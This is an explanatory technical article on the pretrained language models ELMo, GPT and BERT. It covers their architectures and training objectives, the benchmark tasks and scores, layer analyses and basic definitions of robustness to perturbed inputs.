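# ELMo, GPT and BERT: pretrained language representations, their benchmark gains and their robustness to changed inputs

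## Word vectors, language models and the tests used to compare them

ELMo, GPT and BERT are neural networks for processing text, all introduced in 2018. ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) from OpenAI, and BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) from Google. Each network first learned to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then adapted it to particular tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether a film review is favourable. On many standard tests, the adapted networks beat systems designed for a single task. Experiments over the following years showed that rewording or misspelling a sentence could flip a correct answer, and that some changes that should have flipped the answer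 had no effect.

### One vector per word

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. The simplest method gives each word an index in a vocabulary, but the indices don't reflect that "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "tax". By the mid-2010s, most systems instead started from static embeddings, which give each word in the vocabulary one vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that stays the same in every sentence.

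The best-known way of making word vectors is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. In the skip-gram version, training moves through a text one word at a time. A simple classifier uses the current word's vector to predict the words up to ten positions away on either side, and each error slightly adjusts the vectors. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors are also meaningful. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On nearly 20,000 such analogy questions, skip-gram vectors gave the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent network trained on the same data scored 9% and 36%. GloVe,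 a rival set of vectors from Stanford, became just as common an input.

The table of vectors has only one row for each spelling, so all senses of a word like "bank" share a vector. Training moves this vector closer to "money" for sentences about loans and closer to "shore" for sentences about rivers. The result is a compromise that mostly reflects whichever sense is more common in the training text, and any system that uses the vector must work out the intended sense itself. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem with "play" in *Deep contextualized word representations*. Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", and none of the closest ten relates to the theatre.

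Idioms cause a related difficulty. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, pointed out that combining the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" does not give the meaning of the airline Air Canada, so they found common phrases and gave each its own vector. Some researchers tried giving ambiguous words several vectors each. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (2015) describes earlier methods that sorted each word's contexts into clusters before training, which increased the computation needed for training. Contextual representations don't need a list of senses, because the network computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. ELMo, GPT and BERT all work this way and learned to do so by predicting words.

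### Language models, LSTMs and self-attention

A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of words. The chain rule of probability splits that into one prediction per word:

$$p(w_1 \dots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times p(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \times \cdots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token (a word or a piece of a word), $w_2$ the second and so on, $n$ is the number of tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". For "the bank raised rates" the product is p(the) × p(bank | the) × p(raised | the bank) × p(rates | the bank raised). The rule is exact, but the network has to estimate each factor. Training adjusts the network so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. The text already contains that word, so nobody has to label the data. The network must also track context to predict well, because the likely next word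 after "she rowed to the bank and tied up the" depends on which kind of bank it was.

Until about 2017 the usual network for the job was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, meaning one that reads tokens in order and carries information forward. An LSTM carries two vectors, a memory and an output. At each token it goes through four steps:

1. From the new token's vector and the previous output, it computes three "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1.
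2. It multiplies the old memory by the first gate. Entries near 0 wipe out what the memory held there, and entries near 1 keep it.
3. It computes some candidate new content, scales it by the second gate and adds it to the memory.
4. It squashes the memory into a fixed range and scales it by the third gate, which gives the output for this token.

The output at "bank" therefore depends on every earlier word. LSTMs have gates because simpler recurrent networks train badly on long sentences. The error signal shrinks as it travels back through many steps, and early words stop having any influence. LSTMs reduce this problem but still process words one at a time. Information from the first word reaches the fiftieth only after 49 updates, and a computer cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the first 49.

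Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the queue. Their network, the transformer, relies on self-attention, in which each token draws directly on the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once:

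$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps them moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. In "the bank raised its interest rate", the query for "bank" can match the key for "interest" strongly, and the new vector for "bank" then contains much of the value for "interest".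 The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer and stacked six layers.

The attention formula does not include position, so shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs. Vaswani and colleagues therefore had to add a separate position vector to each token's embedding to let the network use word order. The formula also lets every token draw on the tokens before and after it. To train a left-to-right language model, the designer masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. GPT uses this mask. BERT is an encoder, which is a transformer without the mask.

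### Why pretraining was worth having, and two ways to use it

Before 2018, a typical system took its word vectors from unlabelled text and learned nearly everything else from examples labelled by people, including how words combine, how "not" changes a sentence's meaning and which noun a pronoun refers to. In the GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wanted to make more use of unlabelled text because it was abundant, while labelled data for any particular task was scarce and was slow and expensive to produce.

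Unlabelled text was far more plentiful than labelled data. The word2vec team trained on about 6 billion tokens of news. The largest labelled dataset later used in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) had 392,000 training examples, a common sentiment dataset had 67,000, and the smallest had 2,500. Even one large labelled dataset could change what researchers attempted. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) credits a corpus of about half a million sentence pairs with making it feasible to train more complex models of inference.

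A pretrained language model transfers much more to a new task than a table of word vectors does. It can be used in two ways. In feature-based transfer, the pretrained network stays frozen and its vectors serve as input to a separate model for the task. ELMo is the standard example. In fine-tuning, which GPT and BERT use, the developer adds a small output layer and continues training the pretrained weights on the labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues note that frozen features have practical advantages, since the computationally demanding network runs over the data only once and many experiments can then be run with little computation. Fine-tuning leaves very few parameters to learn from scratch, and the same design works for many tasks.

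Fine-tuning a pretrained model does not always work better than using it to supply frozen features. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, tried both methods with ELMo and the smaller version of BERT on seven datasets. Most of the large differences came on tasks that compare two sentences, and these favored frozen features for ELMo and fine-tuning for BERT. On one inference dataset, ELMo scored 79.6% with frozen features and 76.4% with fine-tuning, while BERT scored 84.6% with either method. On a sentence-similarity dataset, fine-tuning raised BERT's score from 82.9 to 87.1. They suggest that fine-tuning works better when the pretraining task resembles the final one, but acknowledge that the comparison is also between an LSTM and a transformer. Fine-tuning still became the usual choice, and *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science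 Text Analysis* (2021) already describes it as the standard procedure.

### The tasks and how they are scored

Four kinds of task account for most of the experiments on these models.

| Task | Datasets | Invented example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (NLI) | SNLI, MultiNLI | Premise: "A woman is tuning a violin." Hypothesis: "The woman is asleep." | Contradiction |
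| Sentiment classification | SST, MR, IMDB | "Two hours I would happily sit through again." | Positive |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD | Passage: "The library opened in 1924 and burned down in 1931." Question: "When did the library open?" | "1924" |
| Sentence similarity | STS-B | "A man is slicing bread." / "Someone cuts a loaf." | A score near the top of the scale |

In NLI the system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with image captions as premises. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), crowd workers read a caption and wrote a hypothesis to fit each of the three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MultiNLI in the same way, and described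 it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Models designed for SNLI did considerably worse on MultiNLI, even though human annotators agreed with one another about equally often on both.

The sentiment datasets all consist of film reviews. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, covers phrases and sentences and comes with either two labels (SST-2) or five, from very negative to very positive (SST-5). MR contains single sentences, and IMDB contains whole reviews, often a couple of hundred words long. A long review has many more places where someone could alter the text.

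SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text in the accompanying passage, so the system only has to choose where it starts and ends. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds over 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In STS-B, people rated the similarity of sentence pairs on a scale up to 5, and systems are usually scored by how well their ratings correlate with the human ones.

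Accuracy, the measure for NLI and sentiment, is the share of test examples with the correct label. MultiNLI has equal numbers of its three labels, so blind guessing gets about 33%. F1 combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of what the system returned that is correct, recall $R$ is the share of the correct material that the system returned, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On SQuAD, precision and recall are calculated over words. If the correct answer is "1924" and the system returns "summer of 1924", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, while the exact-match score is zero. When a question has several acceptable answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over questions (*Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, 2016). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues released the dataset in *SQuAD* (2016), where their best model scored 51.0% on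 F1 and people scored 86.8%.

### Two forms of robustness

All these scores come from test examples that researchers usually collected in the same way as the training examples. Robustness concerns how a model's predictions respond when the input changes. To test it, an experimenter applies a perturbation, which is a usually small change to an input, and checks whether the prediction responds as it should. A prediction can respond correctly in two ways.

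A model's prediction should stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning relevant to the task, and change when that meaning changes. "A woman is tuning a violin" still contradicts "The woman is asleep" after "woman" becomes "lady" in both, but adding "not" before "asleep" removes the contradiction. A classifier that answers "positive" to every review meets the first requirement perfectly, and one that changes its answer whenever a letter changes does well on the second. A high score on only one kind of test therefore proves little. Both kinds also depend on human judgement about whether the meaning stayed the same. People can disagree about near-synonyms, and some substitutions, such as "shoddy" for "cheap" in a hotel review, do change the meaning.

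An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, although the correct answer has not changed. The attacker typically tries many alterations of one sentence and keeps whichever works, so the result is close to a worst case for that model. The standard measure is after-attack accuracy. Suppose a model labels 92 of 100 reviews correctly and the attacker finds a successful alteration for 60 of those 92. After-attack accuracy is then 32%, and it would be lower against a more persistent attacker.

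Under distribution shift, the test data differ from the training data in source, topic, style or period, but nobody has searched for inputs that cause errors. For example, a model trained on film reviews might be tested on reviews of kitchen equipment. The generalisation gap here is accuracy on test data like the training data minus accuracy on the shifted data. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that only five of MultiNLI's ten genres have training examples, so there is a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest. The larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the matched set and 85.9% on the mismatched set, a gap of 0.8 points. This shift is mild because, although the premises come from new sources, crowd workers wrote all the hypotheses to the same instructions.

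## How ELMo builds word vectors from a two-way language model

ELMo computes three vectors for each word in a sentence, taken from successively deeper layers of a pretrained language model, and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights learned separately for each task. One half of the language model predicts each word from the words before it, and the other half predicts it from the words after it. In "The play opened on Friday", for example, the first half predicts "opened" from "The play", and the second half predicts it from "on Friday".

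### From letters to three layers of vectors

ELMo has no table of input word vectors. It builds a vector for "play" from the letters, using a character encoder whose steps appear in a follow-up by the ELMo team, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*:

1. Each character gets a learned vector.
2. A convolution slides 2,048 filters along the word. Each filter responds to some short run of characters, such as a particular ending, and the encoder keeps only its strongest response. The result is 2,048 numbers, however long the word is.
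3. Two "highway" layers transform these numbers. Each has a gate that controls how much of the input passes through unchanged.
4. A learned matrix reduces the list to 512 numbers.

This token vector is still a static embedding, because "play" has the same letters in every sentence. But the encoder produces a vector for any string, including a misspelt word or a name that never occurred in training.

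The LSTMs add context. Two LSTM layers run from left to right. Each has 4,096 units, so its memory holds 4,096 numbers, and a learned projection shrinks its output to 512. The upper layer takes the lower layer's output as its input, and a residual connection adds that input to the upper layer's result. At "play", a softmax turns the upper layer's vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of "opened". Another two LSTM layers run from right to left, starting at "Friday". When they reach "play", they have processed everything after it and use that context to predict "The".

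Peters and colleagues train both directions together. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, training maximises

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \overrightarrow{p}(w_k \mid L_k) + \log \overleftarrow{p}(w_k \mid R_k) \Big]$$

Here $L_k$ is everything to the left of token $w_k$, and $R_k$ is everything to its right. The arrows mark the forward and backward models, which share the character encoder and the softmax layer but have separate LSTM parameters. Each term in the sum uses context from only one side, so the model predicts "opened" once from "The play" and once from "on Friday", but never from both together.

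Peters and colleagues trained the model on the 1B Word Benchmark, about 30 million sentences of news in shuffled order, so it had no context from beyond each sentence. After ten passes its perplexity, averaged over the two directions, was 39.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct word, so 39.7 corresponds to choosing among about 40 equally likely words. An earlier left-to-right model had reached a lower perplexity, 30.0, on the same benchmark. Peters and colleagues halved that model's dimensions to keep the computation manageable for other systems that would use ELMo's vectors. ELMo's network has 94 million parameters, not counting the softmax layer.

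### One weighted sum for each task

After pretraining, each word has a token vector, a lower LSTM vector and an upper LSTM vector. The LSTM vectors have 1,024 numbers each, 512 from each direction placed end to end. The token vector is common to both directions and simply appears twice. ELMo combines the three as follows:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{task} = \gamma^{task} \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j^{task}\, h_{k,j}$$

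In this formula, $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$, where layer 0 is the token layer, 1 is the lower LSTM layer and 2 is the upper one. The weights $s_j$ come from a softmax over three numbers. If these are 0, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The task model learns the three numbers and the scale $\gamma$ from its labelled examples. The mixture therefore has only four parameters, and its weights are the same for every word, including "play" and "Friday".

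Training depended on the scale $\gamma$. ELMo's numbers have a different distribution from those inside the task model, and $\gamma$ lets the task model shrink or stretch them to fit. When Peters and colleagues used only the upper layer and left out $\gamma$, their inference model did much worse than it had without ELMo, and training on another task failed completely. They sometimes also added a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared learned numbers. A large $\lambda$ pushes those numbers towards zero, which makes the three weights nearly equal.

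### Joining the vectors to an existing model

Most task models of the time began with a static embedding $x_k$ for each word and passed it to an LSTM or a similar network. To add ELMo, a developer freezes the language model and replaces $x_k$ with $[x_k; \mathrm{ELMo}_k]$, the two vectors joined end to end, and can leave the rest of the task model unchanged. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues, 2019) does this with parsers, programs that link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The parsers already had a 300-number static embedding and a character-based vector for each word, and the researchers appended the 1,024 numbers from ELMo. In tests on 13 languages, contextual vectors helped a parser that makes a series of local decisions more than one that searches for the best complete tree.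 The researchers attribute this to the vectors bringing information about the rest of the sentence into each local decision.

Some models benefit from a second ELMo mixture, with its own weights, at the output of the task LSTM. On the SNLI inference data, adding this mixture to the one at the input raised development accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. On semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom, it lowered the score from 84.7 to 84.3. Peters and colleagues suggest that the inference model gains because its attention layer, which follows the LSTM, can then use ELMo's vectors directly.

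In most of the experiments, Peters and colleagues trained the language model for one more pass over the task's own text, ignoring the labels, before freezing it. On SNLI, perplexity fell from 72.1 to 16.8 and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. For sentiment classification, the extra pass made almost no difference to accuracy.

### TagLM and CoVe

Two systems from 2017 had already fed contextual vectors to task models. One was TagLM, which Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*. It was built for tasks that label each word, such as named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. TagLM used only the top layers of a forward and a backward language model, which shared no parameters. The vectors raised F1 on named entities from 90.87 to 91.93. This benefit came from training the language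 models on a large amount of unlabelled text, since models trained only on the task's own small dataset did not help. With 1% of the labelled data, the gain grew from about one point to more than three.

In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) created CoVe by training a network to translate English into German. They kept the two-layer LSTM that encoded the English sentence and joined its top-layer output to GloVe vectors. On SQuAD development questions, adding CoVe to GloVe raised F1 from 76.0 to 79.5 when the encoder was trained on about 7 million sentence pairs, but only to 76.5 when it was trained on 30,000. ELMo needs only text in one language, which is far easier to collect than translations. Unlike both predecessors, it uses all the layers.

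### Results on six tasks

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a strong existing model for each of six tasks. One of the tasks, coreference resolution, is to group the phrases in a text that refer to the same person or thing. They measured accuracy on SNLI and SST-5, and F1 on the other four tasks.

| Task | Best earlier single model | Baseline | Baseline with ELMo | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
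| Question answering (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
| Coreference resolution | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
| Named entity recognition | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST-5) | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

The last column shows ELMo's gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. On SQuAD, the baseline scored 81.1, which left a gap of 100 − 81.1 = 18.9 points. ELMo scored 85.8, a gain of 4.7 points, and 4.7 / 18.9 = 24.9%. The same calculation against the best earlier model gives 1.4 / 15.6, or about 9%.

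ELMo set a new record on all six tasks, but the margins are uneven. On SNLI it beat the best earlier model by 0.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.17 between its own training runs, so that record means little. The gains of about three points on semantic role labeling and coreference are much more convincing. The SST-5 result gives a fairly direct comparison with CoVe, because the earlier record of 53.7 came from nearly the same task model with CoVe vectors.

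With ELMo, task models also needed less labelled data and training time. The role-labelling model with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training set as the baseline did with 10%. On the full set, the baseline reached its best development score after 486 passes, and the version with ELMo exceeded that score by the tenth pass.

### What the layers contribute

To find out whether the mixture was worth having, Peters and colleagues compared it with the upper LSTM layer alone, on development data.

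| Vectors added to the task model | SQuAD | SNLI | Semantic role labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| Upper layer only | 84.7 | 89.1 | 84.1 |
| All layers, near-equal weights | 85.0 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| All layers, learned weights | 85.2 | 89.5 | 84.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from having contextual vectors at all. On SQuAD, the upper layer alone accounts for 3.9 of the 4.4 points. Mixing the layers adds another 0.4 to 0.7 points across the three tasks. In *Alternative Weighting Schemes for ELMo Embeddings*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) doubted that such differences meant much, because the comparison used one training run per setting and they had seen SST-5 scores move by up to 1.5 points when only the random starting values changed.

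A retest repeated the comparison with ten runs per setting. When ELMo was the only input, the lower LSTM layer alone beat the upper one on all eight datasets and beat the learned mixture on seven. The choice of layers mattered much less when the task model also had other word vectors. In that case, leaving out the upper layer improved the score on three of five datasets, mostly by very little, and made training 19% to 44% faster. A softmax weight can't be exactly zero, so the full mixture always includes some of the upper layer, even when that lowers the score. These results support giving a task access to the inner layers, but not the claim that it needs all of them.

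Probing gives some idea of what each layer holds. A probe is a very simple classifier that gets only the frozen vectors, so a high score means the information is easy to extract from them. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), a linear classifier scored 97.3% on the lower LSTM layer and 96.8% on the upper one. For word senses, Peters and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sense in a hand-labelled corpus and gave each new word the sense with the nearest average. This scored 67.4 with the lower layer and 69.0 with the upper, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense listed in a dictionary. Syntax is slightly easier to extract from the lower layer and word sense from the upper, though the gaps are only 0.5 and 1.6 points. CoVe's layers showed the same pattern at lower scores. The vectors also separate senses of "play" that GloVe merges. For a sentence about a Broadway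 play, the nearest match was another sentence about actors, and for one about a baseball play it was a sentence about a ballplayer.

The token layer holds much less meaning. In their follow-up, Peters and colleagues tested this layer on word analogies, using an ELMo with four LSTM layers. It solved 74.2% of the grammatical ones, such as "bird" to "birds", but only 11.5% of those about meaning, such as capitals and their countries, compared with 79.2% for GloVe. A word's letters indicate its grammatical form but very little about what it refers to, so ELMo has to add the meaning in later layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a word's vectors vary a lot with context, most of all in the upper layers. On average, one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of that variation.

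Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, also found that ELMo's lower LSTM layer transferred best to other tasks, probably because the top of the network specialises in predicting words. Much larger language models show a similar effect. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beats the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), the last layer was consistently a suboptimal source of text vectors in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine layers. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) argues that ELMo's weighted sum cannot capture interactions between them.

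### Where the design stops

In "The play opened on Friday", the forward half of the vector for "play" depends only on "The play", which could equally refer to theatre or baseball. The backward half depends on "play opened on Friday". Each upper LSTM layer takes input only from the layer below it in the same direction, so the pretrained network never combines the two sides. The task model must learn to combine them from labelled examples alone.

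Devlin and colleagues called ELMo's pairing of two one-way networks a "shallow concatenation", whereas BERT uses context from both sides in every layer. They argued that running two one-way networks takes twice as much computation as running one two-way network and is strictly less powerful. They also argued that the pair suits question answering badly, because if the question comes before the passage, the right-to-left network processes the answer before it reaches the question. They did not train such a pair to test these arguments. When Peters and colleagues replaced ELMo's LSTM with a transformer in each direction, accuracy on MultiNLI fell only slightly, from 79.6% to 79.4%, and the contextual layers ran about three times as fast.

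With ELMo, each task also still needs its own network. The six results above came from six different designs, some of them elaborate. Without the tagger's own recurrent layers, TagLM scored 88.17 on named entities, well below the 90.87 that the full tagger scored with no language model. Peters and colleagues found the same dependence in ELMo when they compared freezing with fine-tuning. With frozen vectors, removing the task LSTM cut the named-entity score on development data from 95.5 to 91.9. With fine-tuning, removing the attention step added between the two sentences cut the score on STS-B, a sentence-similarity test, from 80.2 to 38.5.

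## How GPT pretrains a transformer and fine-tunes all of it

GPT fine-tunes all the weights of one pretrained network, so developers don't have to design a separate network for each task. ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning) did the same for text classification in January 2018, five months before GPT.

### ULMFiT and the risk of forgetting

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, trained a three-layer LSTM in three stages:

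1. The network learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words in all.
2. It goes on predicting words, but now in the task's own text, such as film reviews, without using the labels.
3. Two new layers on top convert its output into a label, and training continues on the labelled examples.

Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had mostly disappointed, and Howard and Ruder blamed the training method. The new layers start with random weights, so their first error signals are of little use to the layers below. If those signals change the whole network quickly, they overwrite what it learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With ordinary fine-tuning on the IMDB film reviews, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose.

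ULMFiT guards against this with gradual unfreezing. Only the top layer trains during the first pass, the next layer down joins it for the second, and so on until the whole network is training. ULMFiT also gives each layer its own learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights:

$$\theta^{l} \leftarrow \theta^{l} - \eta^{l}\, \nabla_{\theta^{l}} J, \qquad \eta^{l-1} = \eta^{l} / 2.6$$

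The weights of layer $l$ are $\theta^l$, its learning rate is $\eta^l$, and $\nabla_{\theta^l} J$ is the gradient of the error $J$ with respect to those weights. If the top layer's rate is 0.01, the rates of the next two layers down are about 0.0038 and 0.0015. Lower layers hold more general knowledge of the language, so they change least. All the rates rise quickly during the first tenth of training and then fall slowly.

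On IMDB, ULMFiT had a test error rate of 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the previous record and 8.2% for CoVe. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

Gradual unfreezing probably contributed less than the learning rates. On IMDB validation data, ordinary fine-tuning had an error rate of 6.87%, and unfreezing alone lowered it to 6.37%. Adding the rise-and-fall schedule lowered it to 5.04%, and adding the layer-wise rates as well lowered it to 5.00%. On two other datasets, unfreezing alone did not change the error rate. Howard and Ruder did not report results for the schedule and layer-wise rates together without unfreezing, so how much unfreezing contributes to the full method is unknown. *Exploring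 the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) later tried gradual unfreezing on a transformer, where it saved some time but lowered the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 83.28 to 82.50.

Howard and Ruder tested their method only on classifying single texts. They thought inference and question answering, which involve relations between several texts, might need new methods.

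### Pretraining on 7,000 books

GPT is a transformer with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. Each layer runs 12 attention operations in parallel, with a mask that hides later tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's 768-number vector separately. The tokens are subwords, so a rare word is split into several tokens.

Radford and colleagues trained the network on BooksCorpus, which contains more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance. ELMo's corpus of news text is about the same size, but its sentences are shuffled. Books let GPT train on unbroken stretches of 512 tokens, so a prediction could depend on something several paragraphs earlier. Training made 100 passes through the books and, according to OpenAI, took a month on eight graphics processors.

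The pretraining objective is causal language modelling, as in the forward half of ELMo. Training maximises

$$L_1(U) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $U$ is the corpus, $u_i$ is its $i$-th token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and $\Theta$ stands for all the parameters. To compute $P$, the network adds a position vector to each token's vector, passes the results through the 12 layers, and compares the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these comparisons into probabilities. On the books, perplexity fell to 18.4. That figure is not comparable with ELMo's 39.7, because both the texts and the tokens differ.

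### Adding the task

For a labelled example with tokens $x_1 \dots x_m$ and label $y$, GPT uses only the vector $h_m$ that the top layer produces for the last token. Because of the mask, no other token can draw on the whole input. A new matrix $W_y$ converts this vector into one score per label, and training maximises the log probability of the correct label over the dataset $C$:

$$P(y \mid x_1 \dots x_m) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_m W_y), \qquad L_2(C) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x_1 \dots x_m)$$

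With three NLI labels, $W_y$ has 768 × 3 = 2,304 numbers. The only other new parameters are vectors for a few marker tokens.

Radford and colleagues also kept the network predicting the words of the labelled examples, to speed up learning and improve generalisation. The combined objective is

$$L_3(C) = L_2(C) + \lambda\, L_1(C), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The added term raises the loss if the network gets worse at predicting text. GPT trains all 12 layers from the start at the same learning rate, without ULMFiT's layer-by-layer protection. That rate peaks at a quarter of the highest rate used in pretraining, and three passes over the task's training data are usually enough.

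Pretraining involved only continuous text, whereas many tasks have inputs in several parts. GPT joins the parts into sequences:

| Task | Token sequence | How GPT gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | *start*, premise, *delimiter*, hypothesis, *end* | The last vector gives a score for each label |
| Similarity | *start*, sentence A, *delimiter*, sentence B, *end*, and a second sequence with B before A | The sum of the two last vectors gives the result |
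| Multiple choice | *start*, passage, question, *delimiter*, one answer, *end*, with a separate sequence for each answer | Each last vector gives one score, and a softmax compares the scores |

For the violin example, the network processes "A woman is tuning a violin", then the delimiter, then "The woman is asleep". Tokens in the hypothesis can attend to the premise, but the mask stops tokens in the premise from attending to the hypothesis. BERT has no such restriction. In a similarity task the two sentences have no natural order, so GPT processes them in both orders.

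In the Story Cloze Test, a system picks the right ending for a short story from two choices. In one item, a student enjoys a concert with her new roommate, and the endings are that they become good friends or that she hates the roommate. GPT processes the story twice, once with each ending, and computes a score for each. If the friendly ending scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the softmax gives the friendly ending a probability of $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.82.

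### Results on 12 datasets

GPT set new records on nine of the 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Earlier best | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Inference, image captions | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Inference, several genres | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| SciTail | Inference, science exams | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| QNLI | Inference, Wikipedia | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| RTE | Inference, news | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Story Cloze | Choosing a story's ending | 77.6 | 86.5 |
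| RACE | School reading exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are equivalent | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |

The scores are F1 for QQP and MRPC, correlations for STS-B and CoLA, and accuracy for the rest. The gains of 8.9 points on Story Cloze and 5.7 points on RACE are notable because both tasks require combining information from several sentences. The earlier records on SNLI, MultiNLI and RACE came from ensembles, which average the predictions of three to nine models, whereas GPT was a single model. GPT's margin on SNLI was only 0.6 points.

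GPT failed most clearly on RTE, which has just 2,490 training examples. The task has two possible labels, so GPT's score of 56.0% is not far above guessing. The earlier best system had trained on several tasks together. Radford and colleagues thought GPT would probably benefit from that too, but had not tried it.

In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned GPT on the much larger MultiNLI and then on RTE, which raised test accuracy from 56.0% to 69.1%. On development data, fine-tuning on RTE alone gave 54.2%, training on both datasets at once gave 68.6%, and training on MultiNLI and then RTE gave 70.4%. The shortage of labelled inference examples therefore explains much of GPT's low RTE score. Phang and colleagues suggested that another cause is that GPT's last token is never used for classification during pretraining. Their evidence is mixed. Training GPT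 first to detect sentences with swapped words raised its RTE score from 58.1% to 66.1% when fine-tuning included word prediction, but lowered it from 57.8% to 56.3% when it did not.

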